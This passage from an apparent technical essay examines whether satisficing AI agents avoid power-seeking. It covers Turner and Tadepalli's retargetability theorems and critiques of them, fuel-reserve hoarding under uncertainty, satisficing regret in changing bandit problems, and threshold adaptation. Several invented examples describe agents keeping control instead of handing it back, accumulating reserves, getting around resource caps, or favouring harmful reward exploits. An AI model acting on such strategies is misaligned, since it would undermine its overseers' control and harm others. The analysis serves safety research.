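These counts result from a property called *retargetability*. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if one reshuffle of the utilities turns every goal for which the rule favours A into one for which it favours B. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this for a maximizer.

Often several reshuffles work. If n of them do, and they never produce the same goal twice, the rule is n-fold retargetable. For such a rule, Turner and Tadepalli proved that among all the reshuffled versions of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This holds because each goal that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two goals share a partner. In Pac-Man, death can swap values with either fruit, so n = 2. If survival led to 500 such outcomes, n would be 500.

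B must contain n copies of A, meaning that relabelling the outcomes turns A into n different parts of B. Having more outcomes than A is not enough. Suppose that surviving gives Pac-Man only a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with those chances reversed. If the three values are 10, 9 and 0, the better gamble is worth 7 when death is worth 9, and 6.3 when death is worth 10. A maximizer now chooses death under four of the six orders. Survival still offers two options against one, but neither guarantees him a particular fruit. Uncertainty about what power would bring can therefore weaken the tendency to seek it.

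The result also depends on whether the goal applies to actions or to final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first actions. If every action except climbing down a ladder leads to death, an agent with goals about actions will tend to choose one of the other four and die, while an agent with goals about final outcomes will tend to climb down and stay alive.

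### Which mild optimizers the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli proved their result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that B contains the required copies of A. One such rule is an expected-utility satisficer that chooses at random among the options that meet its threshold. The result also covers a capped-utility satisficer, because capping the utilities and then reshuffling them gives the same result as reshuffling and then capping.

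A search-and-stop satisficer may avoid seeking power, as the last row of the table shows. It considers death first and accepts it whenever death is worth at least 3, which happens under four of the six orders. A designer could use this by having an agent consider shutting down before any other option. The protection would depend on the search order and would disappear if shutting down scored below the threshold.

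An agent that chooses at random among acceptable options is harder to direct towards a single safe one. Suppose 50 plans pass the threshold and only one ends with the agent shutting down. If the designers gave that plan the highest score, a maximizer would shut down every time, but a random satisficer would do so only one time in 50.

The theorem covers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. Its result can fail for a trusted base distribution, which gives options different probabilities regardless of their utility. In an invented example, an agent can finish a job and hand back control, or keep control in one of two ways. People hand back control 98% of the time and choose each of the other options 1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps control at most 20% of the time, even if the goal ranks both ways of keeping it above handing it back,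 so handing back control is more likely under all six possible rankings of the options. With a uniform base distribution and the same q, the agent would always take the top-ranked option, so it would keep control under four of the six rankings.

In general, the 1/q limit makes power-seeking options less likely than the alternatives whenever their total probability under the base distribution is below q/2.

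This protection can fail if operators discard useless results and run the agent again. Suppose that 98% of the base distribution consists of useless plans, 1% of useful, modest plans, and 1% of useful plans that seize resources. Once the operators discard the useless plans, half of the remaining plans seize resources. Designers therefore need a base distribution that is safe even when restricted to its useful plans.

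Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" rule that always picks the same option, whatever its goal. Because it isn't retargetable, it isn't very useful to people who want agents they can direct to different tasks. A quantilizer with a trusted base distribution is a compromise, since its designers can redirect it, but only among things people already do fairly often.

### What the count leaves out

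In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raised five objections to theorems of this kind. He developed some of them further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He mostly discusses the 2021 theorem, but expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

One objection is that the theorems prove much less than is needed to justify the fear that AI agents will permanently subjugate humanity. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it by any means. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the 2021 paper, power means roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent could want more of it in order to save whales. Whether an agent would subjugate humanity depends on how much power it would seek and what it would sacrifice to get it, which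 the theorems don't establish.

Another objection is that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are 99 other outcomes, replacing the shutdown state with 9,900 similar Dreamland states changes the ratio from 99 to 1 against shutdown to 100 to 1 in favor of Dreamland. Either most agents would then go to Dreamland, in which case adding it would be an easy remedy for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad finds the second possibility more plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

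Thorstad's 2026 paper also argues that reshuffling an agent's goals reveals little about the goal it actually has. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reshuffles of a decent person's values would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that the person helps, because people don't acquire values at random from upbringing and learning. Similarly, designers choose goals and training data with some care. He adds that the models tend to assume agents clever enough to overpower humanity but with little understanding of why they shouldn't.

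The count of outcomes can differ greatly from the probability that an agent takes control. Suppose the agent is a maximizer, and one outcome leaves people in control while 99 do not. If the designers succeed 95% of the time in making the agent rank the good outcome first, only 5% of the agents they build will take control, even though the count is 99 to 1 against people. The count would approximate the real risk only if errors in the goal distributed utilities across the outcomes more or less at random.

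These objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast, but they don't refute a narrower point that matters more for satisficers. If an agent chooses using only expected utility, accepting "good enough" doesn't in itself make it less inclined to keep its options open. Any protection has to come from its goal, the options it has, or some feature such as a base distribution or a search order.

Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but that in many situations none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others, so the idea doesn't help predict which one the agent will choose. He expects it to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. On this view, the theorems give less reason to worry about a satisficer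 that runs a warehouse than about one that could take over an economy.

### From utility functions to trained agents

The theorem concerns a decision rule whose goal someone can reshuffle. For a trained agent, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the rule and the reward as its goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they considered, so changing the reward couldn't redirect it to other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and is probably much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs a separate argument.

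Turner later had reservations too. His post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and doesn't in general train an agent to want reward. If it always did, he points out, a person's own learning process could force them to become a drug addict. The 2022 paper acknowledges the same problem in a footnote. In *danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner lists "power-seeking", "agents" and "optimal" among terms that can distort people's thinking about AI.

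Turner's 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticizes a related counting argument, that trained networks will probably scheme against their developers because so many possible networks would. Some readers replied that the argument's defenders hadn't meant to count networks in that way. Another defended studying ideal agents, arguing that if a design is unsafe even when learning works perfectly, imperfect learning is unlikely to make it safe while leaving it capable. Turner agreed that training powerful systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in varied environments could be a very bad idea, because if "you train for agency, you might well get agency".

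That defence has some force for maximizers, since many learning algorithms aim at high reward, but it is weaker for satisficers. A developer may stop training once a system scores well enough, but this doesn't give the system a threshold, and nothing ensures that the system is equally likely to choose any acceptable plan, as Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer is. The theorem is therefore better evidence about theoretical designs than about any system in use.

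### Reserves against an uncertain future

The theorem doesn't depend on the environment changing. Change gives agents a separate reason to seek power, because an agent that is satisfied now may not stay satisfied. A commenter under *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* observed that more resources let agents achieve their goals "with more certainty". The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, found that only a few tendencies follow when one assumes little about an agent's designers, including a tendency to leave less of the future to chance.

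An invented example shows how strong this motive can be. An agent must keep a stock of fuel above a target, and at each step the stock rises or falls by one unit with equal probability. The rises and falls partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total change after t steps is √t. To be 99% sure of being above the target at step t, the agent needs a starting reserve of about:

2.33 × √t

This reserve is 23 units for 100 steps and 233 units for 10,000 steps. The table gives the approximate reserve for other levels of confidence. Its last column is for an agent that must stay above the target the whole time.

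| Confidence | Above target at step 100 | Above target at step 10,000 | Above target throughout 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 90% | 13 | 128 | 164 |
| 99% | 23 | 233 | 258 |
| 99.99% | 37 | 372 | 389 |

The last column is higher because the stock may fall below the target and recover before the end. No reserve lasts forever, because a random walk of this kind eventually falls below any level.

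Doubling the size of the steps doubles the reserve, and uncertainty about their size can increase it even more. If there is a 10% chance that every step will be ten units instead of one, the reserve needed for 99% confidence at step 100 rises from 23 to about 128. Most of that extra fuel is insurance against the larger steps, which probably won't happen.

The motive's effect on a satisficer depends on whether the threshold applies to expected utility or to utility itself. Let utility be 1 if the stock is above the target at the chosen time and 0 if it isn't. An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 accepts a plan that collects 23 units of fuel for a 100-step job, although it would also accept one that collected a million. If its designers extend the job to 10,000 steps, 23 units give it only a 59% chance of success, and it needs ten times as much to meet its threshold. A capped-utility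 satisficer maximizes the probability of success, so it prefers 37 units to 23 and would prefer 50 to 37 unless something penalized the extra fuel.

In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent strips resources from regions it cares little about and spends them where it gains more. One remedy Thorstad suggests is to bound the agent's utility or make the agent risk-averse. Either would make enormous gains less appealing, but an agent with bounded utility would still want a larger reserve, and risk aversion may strengthen that desire.

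A quantilizer that samples from human behavior would rarely hoard in normal times, but it would be less constrained from hoarding in a crisis, because people also stockpile when they expect a shortage.

None of this shows that the agent would try to take over the world. The reserve grows with the square root of time, so a job that lasts 100 times as long needs only ten times the reserve. Whether 233 units is alarming depends on the unit and on who else needs the fuel. Agents can also reduce uncertainty in other ways, such as sharing reserves. If 100 agents with independent stocks do this, each needs only about 2.3 units for 100 steps instead of 23, though sharing helps much less when a single shock hits them all.

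The ability to restock helps even more. If the agent can raise the chance of an upward step from 50% to 55%, a reserve of 23 gives it a 99% chance of staying above the target forever. A small, steady income can therefore replace an ever-growing reserve. The income also gives the agent a reason to stay switched on, because it ends if the agent stops working.

### Reaching a target and keeping it

These reserves are for an agent that has to *keep* its target met, which gets harder the longer it has to do so. An agent that has to reach the target only once and then stop can benefit from change, and more time makes its task easier. If the stock starts ten units below the target and the agent only waits, the stock has about a 32% chance of reaching the target within 100 steps and about a 92% chance within 10,000.

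The wording of a goal can hide this difference. "Make nine paperclips" is a one-off target, but "See that there are nine paperclips in the drawer" gives the agent a continuing reason to guard against theft, fire and borrowing. Even with a one-off target, a capped-utility satisficer may keep checking whether it has succeeded, so it also needs a rule for when the evidence is good enough to stop.

Some jobs, such as running a power grid or keeping a reservoir full, are ongoing, unlike translating a document. For these jobs, designers can weaken the motive to accumulate in several ways, each with a drawback.

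**Time limits** have the largest effect in the fuel example. Shortening the job from 10,000 steps to 100 cuts the reserve by a factor of ten. Designers could divide a long job into 100 periods of 100 steps and have people restore the reserve to 23 units before each one. But if the agent has a 99% chance of ending each period above the target, it has only a 37% chance of doing so in all 100. The agent must also not care about what happens after the limit, or it will have a reason to leave a large reserve or a helper behind.

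**Lower confidence levels** help less. Going from 99% to 90% nearly halves the reserve but makes failure ten times as likely, which may be acceptable for a warehouse but not for a hospital's electricity supply. At 50%, an agent that only has to be above the target at the end needs no reserve, but one that must stay above it throughout still needs 67 units for 10,000 steps.

**Caps on resources** limit accumulation directly if they also count what the agent's helpers hold. But they can conflict with the agent's confidence threshold. With a cap of 50 units, the agent has only about a 69% chance of being above the target at step 10,000. If it requires 99%, it remains dissatisfied and has a reason to get around the cap, for example by getting someone else to promise it fuel. The designers would have to lower the required confidence to a level the cap allows, shorten the job, or let the target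 change with conditions.

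## Is it easier to learn what is good enough when rewards keep changing?

The agent in the fuel example knew in advance how its stock would vary. Most agents have to learn by trial which options meet the target, and learn again when those options change. A good option is usually easier to find than the best one, so a satisficer might recover from a change sooner than an optimizer. Theorists have tested this idea on bandit problems, in which an agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose.

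### The cost of learning when nothing changes

The usual measure of learning is regret, which adds up how far the chosen arm's average reward falls short of the best arm's at each step. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) studies *satisficing regret*, which adds up how far the chosen arm's average reward falls short of a threshold S. An arm whose average reward is at or above S adds zero regret, so a surplus at one step never makes up for a shortfall at another.

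They show that if at least one arm's average exceeds S, a condition called realizability, a very simple algorithm keeps the total below a fixed amount however long it runs. Simple-Sat tries every arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest observed average if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Each arm below the threshold adds at most this much to its satisficing regret:

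Δ + 2/Δ + 2Δ/Δ*²

Here Δ is how far the arm lies below the threshold S, and Δ* is how far the best arm lies above it. If there are two arms, one 0.5 above S and one 0.5 below, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the total is at most 0.5 + 4 + 4 = 8.5, however many steps the agent plays.

The total stays finite because mistakes quickly become rare. After 50 pulls, the probability that the bad arm's observed average is still above S is at most 0.2%. These probabilities add up to less than 8 over all possible numbers of pulls, so on average the agent makes this mistake fewer than eight times in all. A standard optimizing algorithm has to keep returning to the arms that look worse, in case one of them is the best arm and has only looked worse by chance. The number of these checks grows with log T, where T is the number of steps.

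An agent can't get the same result by exploring for a while and then committing to one arm, because a 0.1% chance of committing to the bad arm gives it an expected loss of 50,000 over 100 million steps.

Reverdy and colleagues had claimed in an earlier paper that satisficing regret must also grow with log T. Michel and colleagues traced the error to an assumption that the agent has to find every arm above the threshold, when finding one is enough.

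The advantage comes partly from the agent's modest aims and partly from the information its threshold provides. Simple-Sat adapts an algorithm for ordinary regret, which also stays constant if the agent knows a value between those of the best and second-best arms. A threshold in that range provides this knowledge.

The bound for Simple-Sat becomes uninformative when some arms lie just below S, because 2/Δ is then very large. This always happens if the arms form a continuous range, such as possible prices. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) avoids the problem with an algorithm called SELECT. In each round, SELECT runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks one of the arms that algorithm played, and tests it. It keeps playing that arm until a cautious estimate of the arm's average drops below S, then starts a longer round. SELECT's satisficing regret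 is constant for several kinds of bandit problem, and the constant depends on how far the best arm's average exceeds S.

Feng and colleagues proved that, with K arms, every algorithm has some problems where its satisficing regret is at least proportional to K divided by that margin. Raising the threshold until only a tenth of the margin remains makes this minimum ten times as high. A satisficer with a very demanding threshold therefore learns little faster than an optimizer.

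An algorithm whose regret is constant on average could still occasionally have a very bad run. For ordinary regret there is a trade-off, because algorithms whose average regret grows only with log T have a relatively high chance of an extremely large total. Feng and colleagues found no such trade-off for satisficing regret. A modified version of SELECT has both constant average regret and a very small chance of a large total. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends this work to agents whose choices use up limited resources.

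Settling for a good enough arm also helps when there are very many arms. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) considers an agent that looks for the first arm within ε of the best. The agent's regret bound needn't grow with the number of arms, but it may lose up to ε at every step for as long as it runs.

### What a single change does

All these results assume that the arms' average rewards never change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) divides the run into L segments. The averages stay fixed within a segment but may change from one segment to the next. In every segment, at least one arm's average reward exceeds the threshold.

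If the agent knew when the jumps came, it could restart Simple-Sat each time, and its regret would be at most 8.5 per segment in the example above. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the agent doesn't know, the best achievable satisficing regret grows as L log T. This is true even for L = 2, so a single jump at an unknown time is enough to rule out a constant bound.

Their hard case has two arms, one at S + Δ and the other at S − Δ, which swap places at every change. Suppose the agent is on the good arm and gets several poor rewards in a row. This may be noise, or the arms may have swapped. If the agent reacts quickly, it will sometimes leave a good arm for a bad one, and a longer run gives it more chances to make that mistake. If it waits for stronger evidence, it spends longer on the bad arm after a real swap. The evidence it needs grows with log T.

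The proof quantifies that evidence. It divides the run into n short blocks, with a single swap at the start of one of them. Someone who later reads the full record of choices and rewards can identify the block with the swap at least a quarter of the time, because the agent must have pulled one of the two arms in each block, and the swap changed both. Identifying one of n blocks that often requires an amount of information that grows with log n.

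The agent can get this information only by risking the bad arm. If it is nearly certain that its current arm is good, it learns almost nothing about the swap from the next reward. Zhang and colleagues proved that the information from one step is at most 4Δ² times the probability that the agent is on the bad arm. Collecting about log n of information therefore takes on the order of (log n)/Δ² steps on the bad arm, each of which loses Δ of reward. When there are several swaps, the proof assumes the reader knows all the others, so the same argument applies to each swap and the losses add up.

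The theorem shows that no algorithm can keep total satisficing regret constant as T grows, but it doesn't show that the regret has to be large. With gaps of 0.5, one swap and T = 100 million, the constants in the proof give a minimum of only about 1.2.

### Testing the current arm

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this rate of growth. It pulls the arms in turn until there is strong enough evidence that one of them exceeds S, then plays only that arm. It keeps testing the arm as it plays, and when there is strong enough evidence that the arm has fallen below S, it goes back to pulling the arms in turn.

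Each test looks at the arm's most recent rewards, using windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a window of w rewards, the algorithm allows for an error of:

β(w) = √(2 × (4 log T + log K)/w)

K is the number of arms, and the logarithms are natural. An arm becomes the leader if its average minus β(w) is at least S for some window. It stops being the leader if its average plus β(w) is below S for some window. Short windows matter most after a change, because long ones still contain rewards from before the change.

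When one arm lies 0.5 above the threshold and the other 0.5 below it, β(w) has to shrink to about 0.5 before a typical average can show which side an arm is on. This takes about 300 rewards when T = 10,000 and about 595 when T = 100 million. Window lengths are powers of two, so the shortest windows that are long enough are 512 and 1,024, although a test can reach a result sooner by chance. The proof requires β(w) to be half the gap, which leaves more room for noise but takes about four times as many rewards.

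A run that is 10,000 times as long therefore needs only about twice the evidence per test. At 0.5 per step, the agent loses 150 over 300 steps on the wrong arm, and it loses a similar amount searching for a new leader. That is far more than 8.5, but even twice that loss is negligible over 100 million steps. The loss becomes serious when changes are frequent. If the arms swapped every 200 steps, the agent would rarely notice a swap before the next one.

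Small gaps also lead to large losses. With arms only 0.1 above and below the threshold, β(w) doesn't reach 0.1 until about 7,500 rewards into a run of 10,000. The agent loses less on each of those steps, but its total loss is still five times as high. A satisficer thus recovers quickly from a change that makes its current arm much worse, but slowly from one that leaves that arm slightly below the threshold.

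### When the constant returns

The hard case depends on a good arm turning bad. Zhang and colleagues proved that satisficing regret is again constant, regardless of L and T, if one arm stays above the threshold throughout and no arm falls from above the threshold to below it. Arms may still rise past the threshold and move freely on either side of it. Simple-Sat works here without modification.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, two arms keep swapping rewards of 0.7 and 0.9, and a third stays at 0.2. A satisficer only has to learn to avoid the third arm, while an optimizer has to detect every swap between the other two. Satisficing helps most in this situation because the changes affect which arm is best but not which arms are good enough.

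An agent can't tell from its own rewards whether the conditions will continue to hold, and Simple-Sat does badly when they fail. Because Simple-Sat averages over its whole history, past success slows its reaction. If an arm has averaged 0.5 above S for 5,000 steps and then drops to 0.5 below, its overall average stays above S for roughly another 5,000 steps, during which the total shortfall below S reaches about 2,500. The windowed test would usually detect the drop within about 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate both when the conditions hold and when they don't.

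The general bound also counts every change in any arm's average reward, even if the average stays on the same side of the threshold. If an arm drifts a little at every step, the number of changes, L, is close to the number of steps, T, and the bound is useless, although the agent may have nothing to relearn.

### Comparing good enough with best

In a changing environment, dynamic regret replaces ordinary regret and measures the shortfall from whichever arm is best at each moment. For L segments, the best algorithms achieve dynamic regret of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors. For gradual drift with a total movement of D, the rate is D^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Without constants, the two rates for abrupt changes compare as follows.

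| Steps (T) | Segments (L) | Satisficing rate, L log T | Dynamic rate, √(LT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | 316 |
| 100 million | 10 | 184 | 31,623 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,210 | 3,162 |

The columns measure different things, so the first two rows don't show that a satisficer learns with far less loss. If the threshold is 0.5 and the agent always plays an arm worth 0.6 while another is worth 0.9, its satisficing regret is zero and its dynamic regret over 10,000 steps is 3,000. The satisficing regret is zero because the agent's standard doesn't count the missing 3,000, not because the agent learned something that a best-seeking agent failed to learn.

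Dynamic regret is the stricter standard. As long as some arm exceeds the threshold S, the shortfall from S is never more than the shortfall from the best arm, so an algorithm with low dynamic regret has low satisficing regret. This is why, in the last row of the table, an agent facing frequent changes can do better on the satisficing measure by using an algorithm that tracks the best arm.

The rates also differ in which gaps between arms they cover. The L log T rate holds for a fixed gap Δ, which appears in the denominator of the full expression, while √(LT) holds for all gaps. If the gap in Zhang and colleagues' lower bound is as small as their theorem allows, about √(13L/T), the minimum satisficing regret is also of order √(LT), so in the worst case over gaps, the satisficing problem is about as hard as the optimizing one.

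Satisficing makes learning easier only when an arm other than the best one is good enough. In their two-arm example, only one arm passes at any time, so finding a good-enough arm means finding the best one. Each step on the bad arm adds Δ to satisficing regret and 2Δ to dynamic regret, so dynamic regret is always exactly twice satisficing regret.

### How predictable is the best arm?

The number of changes is a crude measure of difficulty, since some changes are easy to predict. Min and Russo instead use the *entropy rate* of the best arm. This is how uncertain someone who knows which arm was best in every earlier period would be, on average, about which will be best in the next. If one arm is always best by day and another by night, the best arm changes twice a day but its entropy rate is zero.

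Their main results apply to *Thompson sampling*, a widely used algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is currently the best, given what the agent has seen. They proved that its average dynamic regret per step is at most:

σ × √(2 × number of arms × entropy rate)

σ describes how noisy the rewards are. Suppose σ = 1 and there are two arms, with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step that the other becomes best. The entropy rate is about 0.0079, so the bound is about 0.18 per step. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the bound falls to about 0.022.

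The proof, like Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, relates regret to information. At each step, Thompson sampling either loses little or learns a good deal about which arm is best. The entropy of the full sequence of best arms limits how much there is to learn, and therefore limits the total regret. Min and Russo also constructed problems in which no algorithm does much better than this bound.

They apply it to a website that recommends news articles. In data from Yahoo, the site chose from 19 to 25 articles at a time, and each article stayed in the pool for 17.9 hours on average. In their model with 25 slots, the site replaces about 25 articles during the average lifetime of one article, but the best article changes only about twice. So even a site that aims to recommend the best article has much less to relearn than you would expect from the turnover.

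### Satisficing Thompson sampling

When the best arm changes quickly and unpredictably, the bound becomes too large to be useful. Simon wrote in 1979 that people can satisfice by finding the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. Min and Russo take the second approach by replacing the best arm with an easier target. They use *satisficing Thompson sampling*, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the current target.

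One easier target is to stay with an arm until it is more than D worse than the best arm, then switch to the best. Another is the best sequence of arms with no more than a set number of switches. The agent's total shortfall from the best arm is the reward it loses by aiming for the easier target plus the reward it loses while learning that target. A larger D increases the first loss and reduces the second. For gradual drift, the best D is roughly proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so if rewards drift eight times more slowly, the agent should halve D.

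This kind of satisficing differs from the one Zhang and colleagues study. The tolerance D is relative to the best arm, so the target doesn't change if every arm becomes worse by the same amount. Regret against this target can be negative, because the agent sometimes plays a better arm than the target. The algorithm also requires the probabilities by which the environment changes, while the windowed algorithm only requires T and S.

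The benefit is clearest when change is extremely fast. Suppose each arm's average reward is a fixed part plus a part that jumps to a new random value at every step. Nobody can predict the jumps, so it makes sense to find the arm with the better fixed part and stay with it. Satisficing Thompson sampling does this when its target is based on the fixed parts. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps looking for the arm that is best at the current step. If the fixed parts are 0.5 and 0 and the jumps have a standard deviation of 1, it picks the worse arm about 36% of the time, even after it has learned both fixed parts exactly. It therefore loses about 0.18 in reward per step for as long as it runs.

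### Optimizers that don't chase every change

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which an agent explores too much in a fast-changing world, but not because it optimizes. At each step, the agent tosses one of two coins and gets a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin, again with equal odds of being either kind.

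Thompson sampling tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because that coin has a nearly even chance of being the better one at the moment. It earns at most 75 cents per toss, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents. In a version with many coins like the second, nearly all of which always land tails, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per toss.

The agent that earns 99 cents is also an optimizer. It maximizes total reward and ignores the second coin because anything it learned about that coin would be out of date by the next toss. Thompson sampling fails because it pursues the arm that is best now without accounting for how long the information will stay useful.

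Liu and colleagues' algorithm, predictive sampling, takes this into account without using a threshold. It samples a plausible sequence of future rewards, estimates each arm's present reward from that sequence, and picks the arm with the highest estimate. Future tosses of the second coin reveal very little about the coin now in play, so its estimated chance of heads always stays between about 25% and 76%, and the algorithm never picks it over the first. If the environment doesn't change, predictive sampling behaves just like Thompson sampling. However, it requires a lot of computation, and *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) notes that it doesn't scale efficiently to large problems.

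In *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026) propose an algorithm that weighs immediate reward against information about which arms will be best in future. (This is Alessio Russo, not the Russo of Min and Russo.) In one of their examples, the environment is redrawn at random every round, so the past doesn't help predict the future. Their algorithm always plays the arm with the better average and earns 0.35 per round, while Thompson sampling earns 0.325. They also prove that their algorithm's regret is at most twice Min and Russo's bound for Thompson sampling.

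Another of their examples, with six arms and 100 rounds, counts against satisficing. The rewards change after round 50. In the first half, one arm yields 0.9 on average. The sixth arm yields less, but its exact average identifies which arm will yield 3.0 in the second half, when all the others yield 0.5. Song and colleagues' algorithm uses some early rounds to try the sixth arm and then has almost no regret after the change. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.88 would settle on the 0.9 arm and have no reason to study the sixth, so it would probably have to search again after the change. Stopping at "good enough" avoids useless exploration, but it can also prevent exploration that would have prepared the agent for the change.

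### Learning cost and harm

Satisficing regret measures an agent's losses during learning in terms of the reward it receives. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the agent can have very low satisficing regret and still do great harm.

A satisficer that learns from noisy rewards may even favour the options whose scores are most inflated. In an invented example, three arms have average scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. The 0.6 arm is harmless, but the 0.9 arm gets its score from an exploit that causes damage the score leaves out. With T = 10,000 and the same noise as before, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs about 470 rewards to confirm that the exploit passes the threshold, but about 7,600 to confirm that the harmless arm does. Because it pulls the arms in turn, it will almost certainly confirm the exploit first and make it the leader. Simple-Sat would also settle on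 the exploit, because when several arms pass, it plays the one with the highest average.

A satisficer that knew the scores exactly could accept either arm, but one that needs evidence favors the higher-scoring arm, because a high score is easier to confirm as good enough. Both algorithms try every arm before they settle on one, so they can't avoid the harm from an arm that is disastrous on the first pull. The windowed algorithm tries them all again after each change that makes the leading arm fail.

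## What should happen to the threshold when conditions change?

Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one option exceeds the threshold at every moment. A change in the environment can break that assumption by pushing every option below the threshold, or cause a different problem by lifting nearly every option above it.

### When nothing passes, or nearly everything does

Suppose an agent has 100 plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 points, and a threshold of 91, so ten plans pass. If conditions worsen and every plan loses 20 points, none passes. If conditions improve and every plan gains 50 points, 60 pass.

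When no option meets the threshold, the agent's behaviour depends on a fallback rule, which the word "satisficer" doesn't specify. Simple-Sat picks an option at random. An agent that scores its options by min(E[U], s) maximizes expected utility. SAT-UCB+, another algorithm from Michel and colleagues, does roughly the same, because it falls back on a standard optimizing method. A search-and-stop satisficer with no fallback never stops searching. These agents might behave alike for years and differ only once conditions have become bad.

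Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined one fallback in detail. Their algorithm, Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), plays the arm with the highest value of:

share of past trials × (average reward − threshold)

If some arms pass, this rule favours those the agent has tried most. If none passes, it favours arms the agent has tried little, because it multiplies each arm's shortfall from the threshold by that arm's share of the trials. Over time, this product becomes about equal for every arm. With arms that pay 0.8 and 0.6 on average and a threshold of 1, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent plays the better arm only two-thirds of the time, however long it runs. With a threshold of 0.81, it would play the better arm about 95% of the time. So a threshold slightly out of reach does little damage, but one far out of reach makes the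 agent choose almost at random. In simulations with eight arms and a threshold of 1, the total reward the agent lost by not always playing the best arm grew at a constant rate.

A threshold that is too low has the opposite effect. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives an example in which an RS agent has tried one arm seven times, with an average of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, neither arm passes and the agent tries the second again. If the threshold is 0.3, both pass, and the agent stays with the worse arm because 7 × 0.1 is more than 2 × 0.3. This is partly reasonable, since seven trials are better evidence than two that an arm passes, but the agent may never discover that a higher reward was available.

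The bigger worry about low thresholds is safety. Armstrong imagined a satisficer that can meet its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also first write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the threshold, so Armstrong concluded that designers who want an agent to do no more than necessary have to build that in deliberately.

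Better conditions weaken any restraint that a fixed threshold provides, even if nobody changes the agent. In the example of the 100 plans, suppose the plan worth 45 points involves stripping a forest. The threshold of 91 used to rule it out, but after the improvement the plan is worth 95 and passes.

### Thresholds that follow experience

One remedy is to let the threshold move with the rewards the agent receives. A common rule is:

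s_new = (1 − a) × s + a × r

Here r is the latest reward and a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the threshold moves. Suppose an agent's threshold is 10, the same as the reward from its usual option. That reward then drops to 6 for five steps before it recovers. If the agent keeps choosing the option, the threshold moves as follows.

| Step | Reward | Threshold after the step, a = 0.2 | Threshold after the step, a = 0.5 |
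| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The better speed depends on what else has changed. If only this option got worse and another still gives a reward of 9, the agent should look for it. With a = 0.5, its shortfall is down to about 0.1 after five steps, so an agent that ignores small shortfalls will soon stop looking. With a = 0.2, the shortfall is still 1.3. But if every option has dropped to 6 or below, looking wastes time and the faster threshold is better. The agent can't distinguish these cases using only the rewards of one option.

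The slower threshold also lags during the recovery. After step 6 the usual option is worth 10 again, but the agent would still accept an option worth 8. At a = 0.01 the threshold takes 69 steps to close half of any gap, so the agent would accept worse options for much longer.

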